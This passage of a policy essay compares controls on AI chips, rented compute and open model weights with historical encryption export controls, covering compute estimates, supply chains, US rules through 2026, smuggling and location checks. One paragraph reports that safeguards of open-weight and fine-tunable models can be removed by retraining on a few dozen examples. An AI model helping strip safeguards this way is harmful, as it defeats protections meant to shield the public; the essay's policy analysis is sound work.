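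Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40 percent is realistic for a large run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. At 40 percent utilisation, Grok-3 therefore needed 4.6 × 10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7), or about 36,000 chip-years. The table applies the formula to three of Epoch AI's estimates.

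| Model | Year | Training FLOP | H100 chip-years | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1,700 | 6 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3,000 | 11 days |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 36,000 | 4.4 months |

A home computer with a hundredth of an H100's speed would need 3.6 million years to train Grok-3, even if it had enough memory.

Epoch AI based the Grok-3 figure on the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk. When a developer discloses too little for such an estimate, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. For models whose compute it knew, these inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even if the Grok-3 figure were too high by that factor, the training run would still have taken about 17,000 chip-years. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.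 Developers have disclosed little about more recent models, but the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Improving an AI model also takes far more additional compute than strengthening encryption did. Moving from DES to a 128-bit cipher took only slightly more work, but in measurements from 2020 that Sastry and colleagues reproduce, ten times the compute lowered a language model's prediction error by only about a tenth. Developers keep paying for more compute because small reductions in error can bring useful new abilities.

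Faster PCs made encryption easier because the amount of computation it required stayed the same. In AI, the amount of computation used for training has grown faster than the hardware has improved. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the compute a dollar could buy doubled every two to two and a half years. At those rates, over five years the compute used in a leading training run grows about 1,000-fold, while compute per dollar grows only four- to sixfold. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability, but so far developers have used those gains to build more capable models.

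### Inference and memory

A model is trained once, but answering each question takes new computation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the requirements for running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI assumes the model runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which share 13.4 terabytes of fast memory.

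The chips first process the user's whole prompt at once and store the results. The speed of this stage depends mainly on how many operations the chips can perform per second. They then write the answer one token at a time, fetching the weights from memory again for each token. The speed of this second stage depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processors. Each chip in the rack can read about 8 terabytes a second, perhaps 80 times as much as a typical PC.

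The 72 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs one fetch per token, so it takes at least 0.87 seconds. But the chips can use each fetch for many users' answers at once. By Epoch AI's idealised figures, each extra user with an 8,000-token prompt adds only half a millisecond to the time for a whole answer. The rack can therefore serve 400 users in about 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.87 seconds for one. Adding users continues to help up to about 870, when calculation becomes the limit. Real systems are slower, but they still benefit from sharing fetches.

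A person could run Kimi K2.6 slowly at home on a workstation with more than 500 gigabytes of memory. A company with millions of customers needs racks like Epoch AI's, and more of them as prompts get longer. The stored results take up 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt and about 4.5 gigabytes for a 128,000-token prompt, which is a realistic length for AI agents that work through long tasks on their own.

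Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and related GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion tokens a second in reply to the shorter prompts, but only 500 million in reply to the longer ones. It puts demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. The demand figures are rough, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are. The spread of encryption didn't depend on a supply of new chips, because each new user encrypted messages on a computer he already owned.

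### Why scattered computers are a poor substitute

When Damien Doligez used a network of workstations to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, each computer searched its own range of keys and didn't need to communicate with the others until one found the answer. If AI training could be divided up like this, a government or company without AI chips could use a few million office PCs instead.

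One obstacle is memory. During training, the chips store several numbers for each weight, including the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. A common method uses 16 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights takes 16 terabytes. That would fill 200 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, before processing any text. Developers have to split the model across many chips, and each chip must wait for results from others before continuing.

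Fast links between chips matter for the same reason. Developers also divide the training text among groups of chips, and after each step the groups combine their corrections to the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, the corrections for a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second would take 44 hours to send them, and a training run has many thousands of steps. In a data centre, 1,000 chips with links of 400 gigabits a second could each send a thousandth of the corrections in 0.04 seconds.

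Sastry and colleagues therefore doubted that the chips in phones and other consumer devices could train or run the most powerful models. Researchers are looking for ways to train over slower connections, but the largest known training runs still use chips in data centres.

### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip passes through several firms before it reaches a data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the main steps. Companies such as Nvidia design the chip, and most of them pay the Taiwanese company TSMC to make it. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Memory companies supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package.

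The table shows how few firms control each step. The fabrication figure comes from Epoch AI's study of supply in 2025, and the memory shares come from SamMobile (2026), a technology news site. The other figures are from Epoch AI's overview.

| Step | Main firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, late 2025 |
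| Fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced chips of all kinds, 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18%, second quarter of 2026 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | 100% |

Memory and packaging limited AI chip production most in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the packaging AI chips need, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor production. Phones and other products took most of the rest. TSMC could therefore have made many more AI processors if more memory and packaging had been available. These shortages can ease without a new supplier. TSMC increased its packaging capacity about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

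A new supplier would have a much harder time than the makers of cipher machines did. Smith-Corona could make the M-209 in a typewriter factory, but an EUV machine weighs 165 tons, and Sastry and colleagues say the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also mention a view that manufacturers could make advanced chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. In memory, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* by Counterpoint Research shows that a new Chinese competitor, CXMT, raised its share of the overall market for computers' main memory from 4 to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026. HBM is built from the same kind of memory but is more demanding to make.

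Much of this supply chain is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so American officials need those governments' cooperation, much as they needed that of their allies in COCOM.

### Chips as a controllable good

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues rated computing power "high" on all four features that they think make it governable, and rated data and algorithms lower on each. AI chips also largely have the four properties that made cipher machines controllable, although developments since 2024 have made this less clear-cut.

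AI chips still come from few suppliers. Nvidia faces more competition in chip design than in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90 percent. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But TSMC makes both companies' chips, so officials who want to limit production still have one main manufacturer to deal with.

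AI data centres have become easier to see. Sastry and colleagues used a cluster of 20,000 H100s as their example of an AI supercomputer. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis had the computing power of about 550,000 H100s, and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana had about 500,000. Buildings that large need power lines, cooling equipment and permits. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite photographs also can't show what the chips inside are calculating.

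It is harder for outsiders to count AI chips than to find the data centers that house them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) can only estimate that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Google presumably knows the real number, so a regulator who can demand records could get a much more accurate count.

Operations per second also measure only part of what makes a chip useful. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips. An export rule based only on operations per second would miss improvements in either.

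The biggest difference between chips and encryption programs is that chips can't be copied. A smuggled H100, which cost $34,000 new, is still one chip, and two people can't use its full power at once. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with algorithms, which they describe as hard to control, citing the US government's failed attempt to restrict RSA in the 1970s. A chip's owner can also cut off anyone who rents it, whereas a firm that had sold a cipher machine to a foreign ministry could not switch it off. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, which could disconnect them.

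Office computers can't replace AI chips at the frontier. But companies also use AI chips for a great deal of ordinary work, such as choosing the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Controls on AI chips therefore affect many businesses that aren't building frontier models. Encryption controls also became expensive to keep as ordinary commercial use grew.

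A small leak in export controls could supply enough chips for one training run the size of Grok-3's. Such a run needs 100,000 H100s for about four months, and companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so it would use half a percent of the total. Competing with the leading companies takes many more chips, because they also run experiments and serve customers. OpenAI grew its computing power from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, and used roughly half of its compute for inference in 2025.

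In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. They compare chips to uranium, which governments track as a physical material, and want officials to know where high-end chips are and confirm that owners have scrapped old ones. The comparison fits the hardware well, but chips are used to produce trained models, which are files people can copy, and nothing comparable happens to uranium when it is made into a nuclear weapon.

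### Compute as a measure of danger

Even perfect chip controls would be of limited use if dangerous AI needed few chips. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy wrongly treats the compute used to train a model as a measure of the threat it poses. They point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. They also describe Zhousidun, an image dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

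Training an image-recognition model might take 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 40 percent utilisation could complete in about seven hours. A home computer a hundredth as fast would take a month. No plausible limit on exports of data-centre chips would prevent someone from training such a model at home.

Their other main example is less convincing. Chinese companies trained strong language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that met the American export limits of the time, but these were still AI chips for data centres. The example shows that officials had set the limits too high to stop such models, or that better methods had made up for weaker chips. It doesn't show that developers could manage without AI chips.

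Sastry and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They called training compute only a rough proxy for what a model can do and said governments would need other measures for small specialised systems, including military ones. The disagreement is mostly about which dangers matter. Someone worried about target recognition in drones has little reason to count H100s, but the count is more useful to someone worried about a general model that can help with many kinds of cyberattack or weapons research, because the most generally capable models have so far needed enormous training runs.

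When Epoch AI checked its method, models' test scores predicted their training compute to within a factor of about two on average, but only after it limited the comparison to models trained with similar efficiency. It did not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computing while they answer. Training compute is therefore a fair guide to general ability among similar models of the same period, but a poor one across periods or types. The scores also came from tests of knowledge, mathematics and similar subjects, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

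Gupta and Reddie want officials to judge systems by the harm they can do, using tests that evaluators keep up to date. This would be a better way to regulate finished models, but export licensing would still need a measure of hardware, because officials must decide on a shipment of chips before anyone has trained a model on them.

They also warn that without a clear definition of the danger, officials can move a compute limit whenever commercial priorities change. Even an unchanged limit goes out of date. In 2023 President Biden ordered special oversight of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The first model Epoch AI identified above that limit was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 40-bit limit on encryption keys also went out of date as computers improved, but a key of a given length still took the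 same number of guesses to find, whereas the same 10^26 operations will produce a more capable model as training methods improve.

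## How well controls on AI chips have held

Officials have also had to keep revising the limits on AI chips since first imposing broad controls in October 2022. Chinese companies still get advanced computing power through licensed purchases, smuggling and rented capacity in data centres abroad. Congress has published figures for the licences, but the amounts smuggled and rented are much less certain.

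### Rules from 2022 to 2025

The first broad rule dates from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chip companies, said the rule limited the development and production in China of certain chips and the equipment for making them. The rule also required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China.

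The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by offering the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau replaced link speed with performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the new rule also extended licensing to 43 countries, because chips were reaching China through firms elsewhere.

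Since 17 November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips are going to a subsidiary elsewhere. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement remained in force.

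Officials had needed to confirm it because the government abandoned the next rule. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and added an entry for model weights. It also told companies to treat some rentals of computing power as a warning sign, such as those that would help train a controlled model for a firm based outside a list of favoured countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule.

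Nothing replaced it for a year and a half. By July 2025 officials had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand (Bangkok Post, *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*), but they didn't issue them.

### The H200 opening

In December 2025 President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, under a plan that included a 25 percent fee for the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials, who had previously presumed they would refuse such exports, would now judge each application on its merits if the chip fell below two limits.

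One limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The other limit is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth largely determines how fast a chip can generate answers. Nvidia's newer GB200 exceeds this limit, at about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

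The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, though it may test a sample of the chips.
- The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users with ties to China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

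The laboratory test resembles the State Department's old check on 40-bit software. The first two conditions have no counterpart in the encryption rules, because exporting a copy of a program doesn't reduce the supply at home. Each H200 sold to China is one that an American company can't have, so chip controls can protect domestic supply as well as deny chips to foreign buyers.

### The rule of November 2026

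The latest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Reports give different dates for it because the Bureau dated its announcement 15 November and filed the text for public inspection on the 16th. Under its terms, the rule took effect on publication, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms was on 19 November.

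The rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also formally repeals the worldwide rule of January 2025.

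The rule's larger innovation is to cover rented computing power. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across linked data centres. At 16,000 per chip, that is 750 H100s or H200s, the same figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch.

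A company with 750 H100s would need about 2.3 years to repeat GPT-4's training, which took roughly 1,700 chip-years, and 48 years to repeat Grok-3's. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business computing and small models but not frontier training. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a Chinese shopping site can keep renting chips to recommend products.

The control also covers chips that have already left the United States. If the owner of a data centre in Malaysia starts renting significant computing power to a Chinese company, the owner must get a licence, even if the chips were originally sold legally. Owners who were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions." The main threat is to refuse further supplies, as it was for the foreign ministries that bought cipher machines. This threat has force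 because owners must keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

### A dispute over what was already illegal

The Bureau calls the rental control a "logical extension" of existing rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it also claims that a 2023 rule had already made many of these rentals illegal. That rule covered chips "for an entity" based in China, and the Bureau now reads this to include chips in other countries that a Chinese company uses remotely.

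This reading has surprised many lawyers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past rentals "contestable".

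The answer affects any judgement of how well the controls have held. If the Bureau is right, Chinese companies and the providers they rented from broke the rules on a huge scale for three years. If it is wrong, the companies used a lawful service that the rules did not cover, and the problem was more with how the rules were written than with how they were enforced.

### Licensed sales

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. Officials approved 879,868, or about 26 percent, between December 2025 and May 2026. The table combines each buyer with its subsidiaries, using figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show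 Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Others | | | 307,868 |

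Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. However, some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after officials had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

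If all the approved H200 chips had arrived, their combined computing power would have been about half of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. Running together at 40 percent utilisation, they could have repeated Grok-3's training in about two weeks.

But very few of them seem to have arrived. The tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report from May that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

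The American government had approved these sales, so its refusals can't explain why the chips didn't arrive. The conditions on the licences may have put buyers off, or the Chinese government may have discouraged the purchases. Either way, the 879,868 approvals show how far American policy had loosened, but they don't measure how much computing power China gained.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

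Smuggling is much harder to measure, and trade figures give only a hint of it. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies. But American companies such as Oracle were building data centres in Malaysia at the same time, and other data centres there rented legally bought chips to customers abroad. Import figures alone can't show how much of the rise came from these uses and how much from smuggling.

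Prosecutions provide stronger evidence of smuggling, but they cover less of it. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the final destination of AI servers, in a case that also involved sales to Malaysia. Such a case can establish where a particular batch of machines went, but the number of prosecutions depends on both how much smuggling there is and how hard officials look for it.

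The most prominent case so far is Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) says it provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. It also reports suspicions that Megaspeed diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China itself, violating export rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company.

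The evidence for renting is much stronger than the evidence for diversion. Renting is part of Megaspeed's business, but the company is only suspected of moving chips into China, and nobody has published a count of missing chips. Huang had earlier said there was "no evidence" of diversion, though he was speaking generally and Nvidia had an obvious interest in the question.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. The Commerce Department did not do so. Senator Maria Cantwell, who as a representative had tried to loosen the encryption rules in 1994, demanded to know why the department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May 2026. This is weak evidence of how many chips leaked, but it suggests that part of the problem was the government's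 reluctance to act, since officials knew the company's name and could have cut off its supply.

Mast's committee also says that some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts". If so, smugglers may have tried to get chips through the licensing system itself. But Mast is a critic of the sales, and his committee says only that these were possible fronts.

### Renting in other countries

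Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access to chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

This is a projection made before the November rule took effect, and it depends on an estimate of the computing power inside China, which includes an unknown number of smuggled chips. If it is roughly right, renting has been a major source of computing power. Washington can restrict renting more easily than smuggling, because a rented chip stays in a known building and its owner can disconnect the customer. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which would make it easier to check who has which chips.

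On the Institute's figures, ending rentals altogether would remove at most a quarter of China's computing power. The loss should be smaller, because the rule exempts recommendation systems and customers below the threshold, and officials can grant licences. It also depends heavily on whether data centres know who their customers really are. Katten say that if a data centre won't give its supplier information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking.

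Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a November 2026 post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be exported to China. The claim is difficult for others to check, and it leaves open whether the companies used smuggled chips or rented ones. If the claim is true, the controls failed to deny advanced chips to some of China's best developers, but it gives little indication of how many they had.

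### Location checks in chips

A chip that could prove where it was would make smuggling easier to detect. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware, so that another computer can't answer for it, and sends it back. The server then measures how long the reply took, which limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

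Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds.

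A delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so a slow network may raise a false alarm about a chip that hasn't moved. The check works best with a server near every large data centre. It can replace much of the work of counting chips in person, since inspectors need to visit only the sites where chips fail to respond or respond too slowly.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have some form of location verification before export. It would also require exporters to tell the government if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere other than its licensed location. This would help most with smuggling. It would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because a chip in Malaysia that serves a company in Beijing is still in its licensed location.

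Location checks, like the Clipper chip, put a government policy into hardware. People who disliked Clipper could use PGP for free, but a company that dislikes location checks can't replace an H200 with a free program. The checks are also less intrusive than Clipper, since they reveal where a chip is but not what it is calculating. Foreign customers may still worry that a chip that reports its location to Americans could later do more, which would give them a reason to prefer other suppliers.

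### Lost computing power or faster substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that they have deprived Chinese developers of a great deal of computing power. The best evidence is that Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries, and that sellers applied to send them 3.4 million chips within months of H200 exports opening. Neither fact is conclusive. Sellers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected officials to cut the number, and some Chinese companies would rent abroad anyway to serve foreign customers. But Chinese companies probably would not have gone to so much trouble if they already had enough computing power.

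Critics reply that restricted chips still reach China and that the controls encourage it to replace American chips. Huang repeatedly argued that the United States would gain by letting Nvidia sell more in China. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, due in 2027, mostly on Huawei's chips. But other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. China might also have built up its own chip industry without the controls, though probably more slowly.

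Both sides could be right, much as the encryption controls failed to stop determined users but slowed everyone else. The chip controls could be limiting Chinese companies' computing power now while also giving them a reason to build an industry that will make the controls useless later. The two sides disagree mainly about which effect is larger, and when.

Comparing prices would help to settle the first part. If the controls are causing a shortage, renting an H200 for an hour should cost a Chinese company noticeably more than an American one. If the two prices are close, the controls hardly matter, because either enough chips are getting through or Chinese substitutes are good enough.

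The argument about substitution depends partly on whether Chinese chip factories are working at full capacity. If Huawei can sell every chip it can make, letting China buy more Nvidia chips would add to the country's computing power without taking many sales from Huawei. If the factories have spare capacity, Nvidia would take some of Huawei's customers and might slow Huawei's progress. Allowing H200 sales to China could have tested this, but too few of the chips arrived.

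The February 2027 deadline for data centres may provide a better test. If officials enforce it and Chinese developers then delay new models or limit how much customers can use them, that would mean the developers had depended on rented American chips and had no good replacement. If the developers carry on as before, Chinese chips may have filled the gap, or the renting may never have stopped. Finding out which would require the data centres' own customer records.

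## Model weights: the part of AI that can already be copied

Controls on chips and rented computing power limit who can make and run a model, but they don't cover the file of weights that training produces. Once a developer publishes that file, people can copy it as freely as they copied PGP, and nobody can recall the copies. Unlike PGP, which ran on any office computer, the largest published models need AI chips to run.

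### Downloading Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, stored in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. The format also needs an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights, which raises the total to about 1,490 gigabytes. The actual download is larger, at 1,560 gigabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), probably because Moonshot stored some parts of the model more precisely.

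The file would take 35 hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second, three and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second, and 21 minutes at 10 gigabits, a speed many universities have. It also fits on a 2-terabyte portable drive in a traveller's coat pocket, where a customs officer is no more likely to notice it than a floppy disk that held a cipher.

Moonshot kept some control through the licence. If a company sells access to AI models and its group earns more than $20 million in 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Moonshot can enforce this against a large, identifiable cloud company, but hardly against an anonymous user. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers selling access to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most at Moonshot's own price.

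### The hardware to run it

A computer has to hold the weights in fast memory to answer quickly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 needs 20 H100s, which would have cost $680,000 new. The model's page lists a Dell server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible. Together, the eight chips have more than 2 terabytes of fast memory, so one server can hold the weights.

A home computer can run the model too, but only very slowly. Kimi K3 divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only 16 of 896 for each token. Counting the parts that every token uses, each token needs 104 billion weights, or about 55 gigabytes. A PC without enough memory could leave the file on its drive and read the weights needed for each token. If the drive reads 5 gigabytes a second, each token takes about 11 seconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about three hours. Kimi K3 also writes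 out its reasoning before it answers, and if the reasoning and answer total 10,000 tokens, the user waits more than 30 hours.

A perfect copy of Kimi K3 is therefore of little use to a government that can't get AI chips. But a Chinese company can rent enough chips abroad to hold 37 copies and stay within the licence-free limit of about 750 H100s. Most people don't need their own chips, because they can use a model that someone else hosts. At the usual price of $15 per million tokens of output, a 1,000-token answer costs one and a half cents, and users can try another host if one turns them away.

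### Compressed and smaller models

Programmers can shrink a published model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, though the model loses some accuracy. Within weeks of Kimi K3's release, someone outside Moonshot had posted a shrunken version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. At 2.5 bits, each weight can take only five or six possible values, so the method chooses those values separately for each group of weights, usually 512 at a time. The shrunken weights fit on 11 H100s instead of 20, but at about 875 gigabytes they still need 27 times the memory of a good laptop.

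Smaller models do fit on a laptop. In November 2026, Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop. At half a byte each, its 27 billion weights take up 13.5 gigabytes. If the model uses every weight for each token, a PC that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory could produce at most seven tokens a second, which is roughly as fast as a person reads.

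Qwen 3.8 27B has about a hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how easy it has become to run such models locally. Alibaba released an earlier version, Qwen3.5, in February 2026 with instructions and compressed copies for local use, and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio handle most of the setup. When a model runs locally, nobody else sees what the user asks. Gomes cites Qwen3.5 for its availability, not its test scores, so the example shows how many people can run such models but not how much harm they could do with them.

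Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to drop its safeguards. According to Gomes, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that this took a few dozen training examples and only minutes. He adds that closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers retrain them. In one experiment, researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can withdraw its retraining service or expel a customer, while Moonshot has no way to stop someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 from retraining it.

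### The gap between open and closed models

Published weights matter more to export control the closer they come to the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports longer gaps, found by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. If these figures are right, a control on closed models delays wide access to a given level of ability by four to eight months, provided someone keeps publishing weights.

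Moonshot's own results suggest a shorter gap. Its table compares Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic had released five weeks earlier. Kimi K3 led 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, but trailed 43.5 to 53.3 on a set of very hard academic questions and 58.3 to 66.1 on a test of operating a computer. The SWE-Marathon lead is doubtful because a weaker model answers when Fable's safeguards block a request, which Moonshot acknowledges happened on 35 percent of the tasks.

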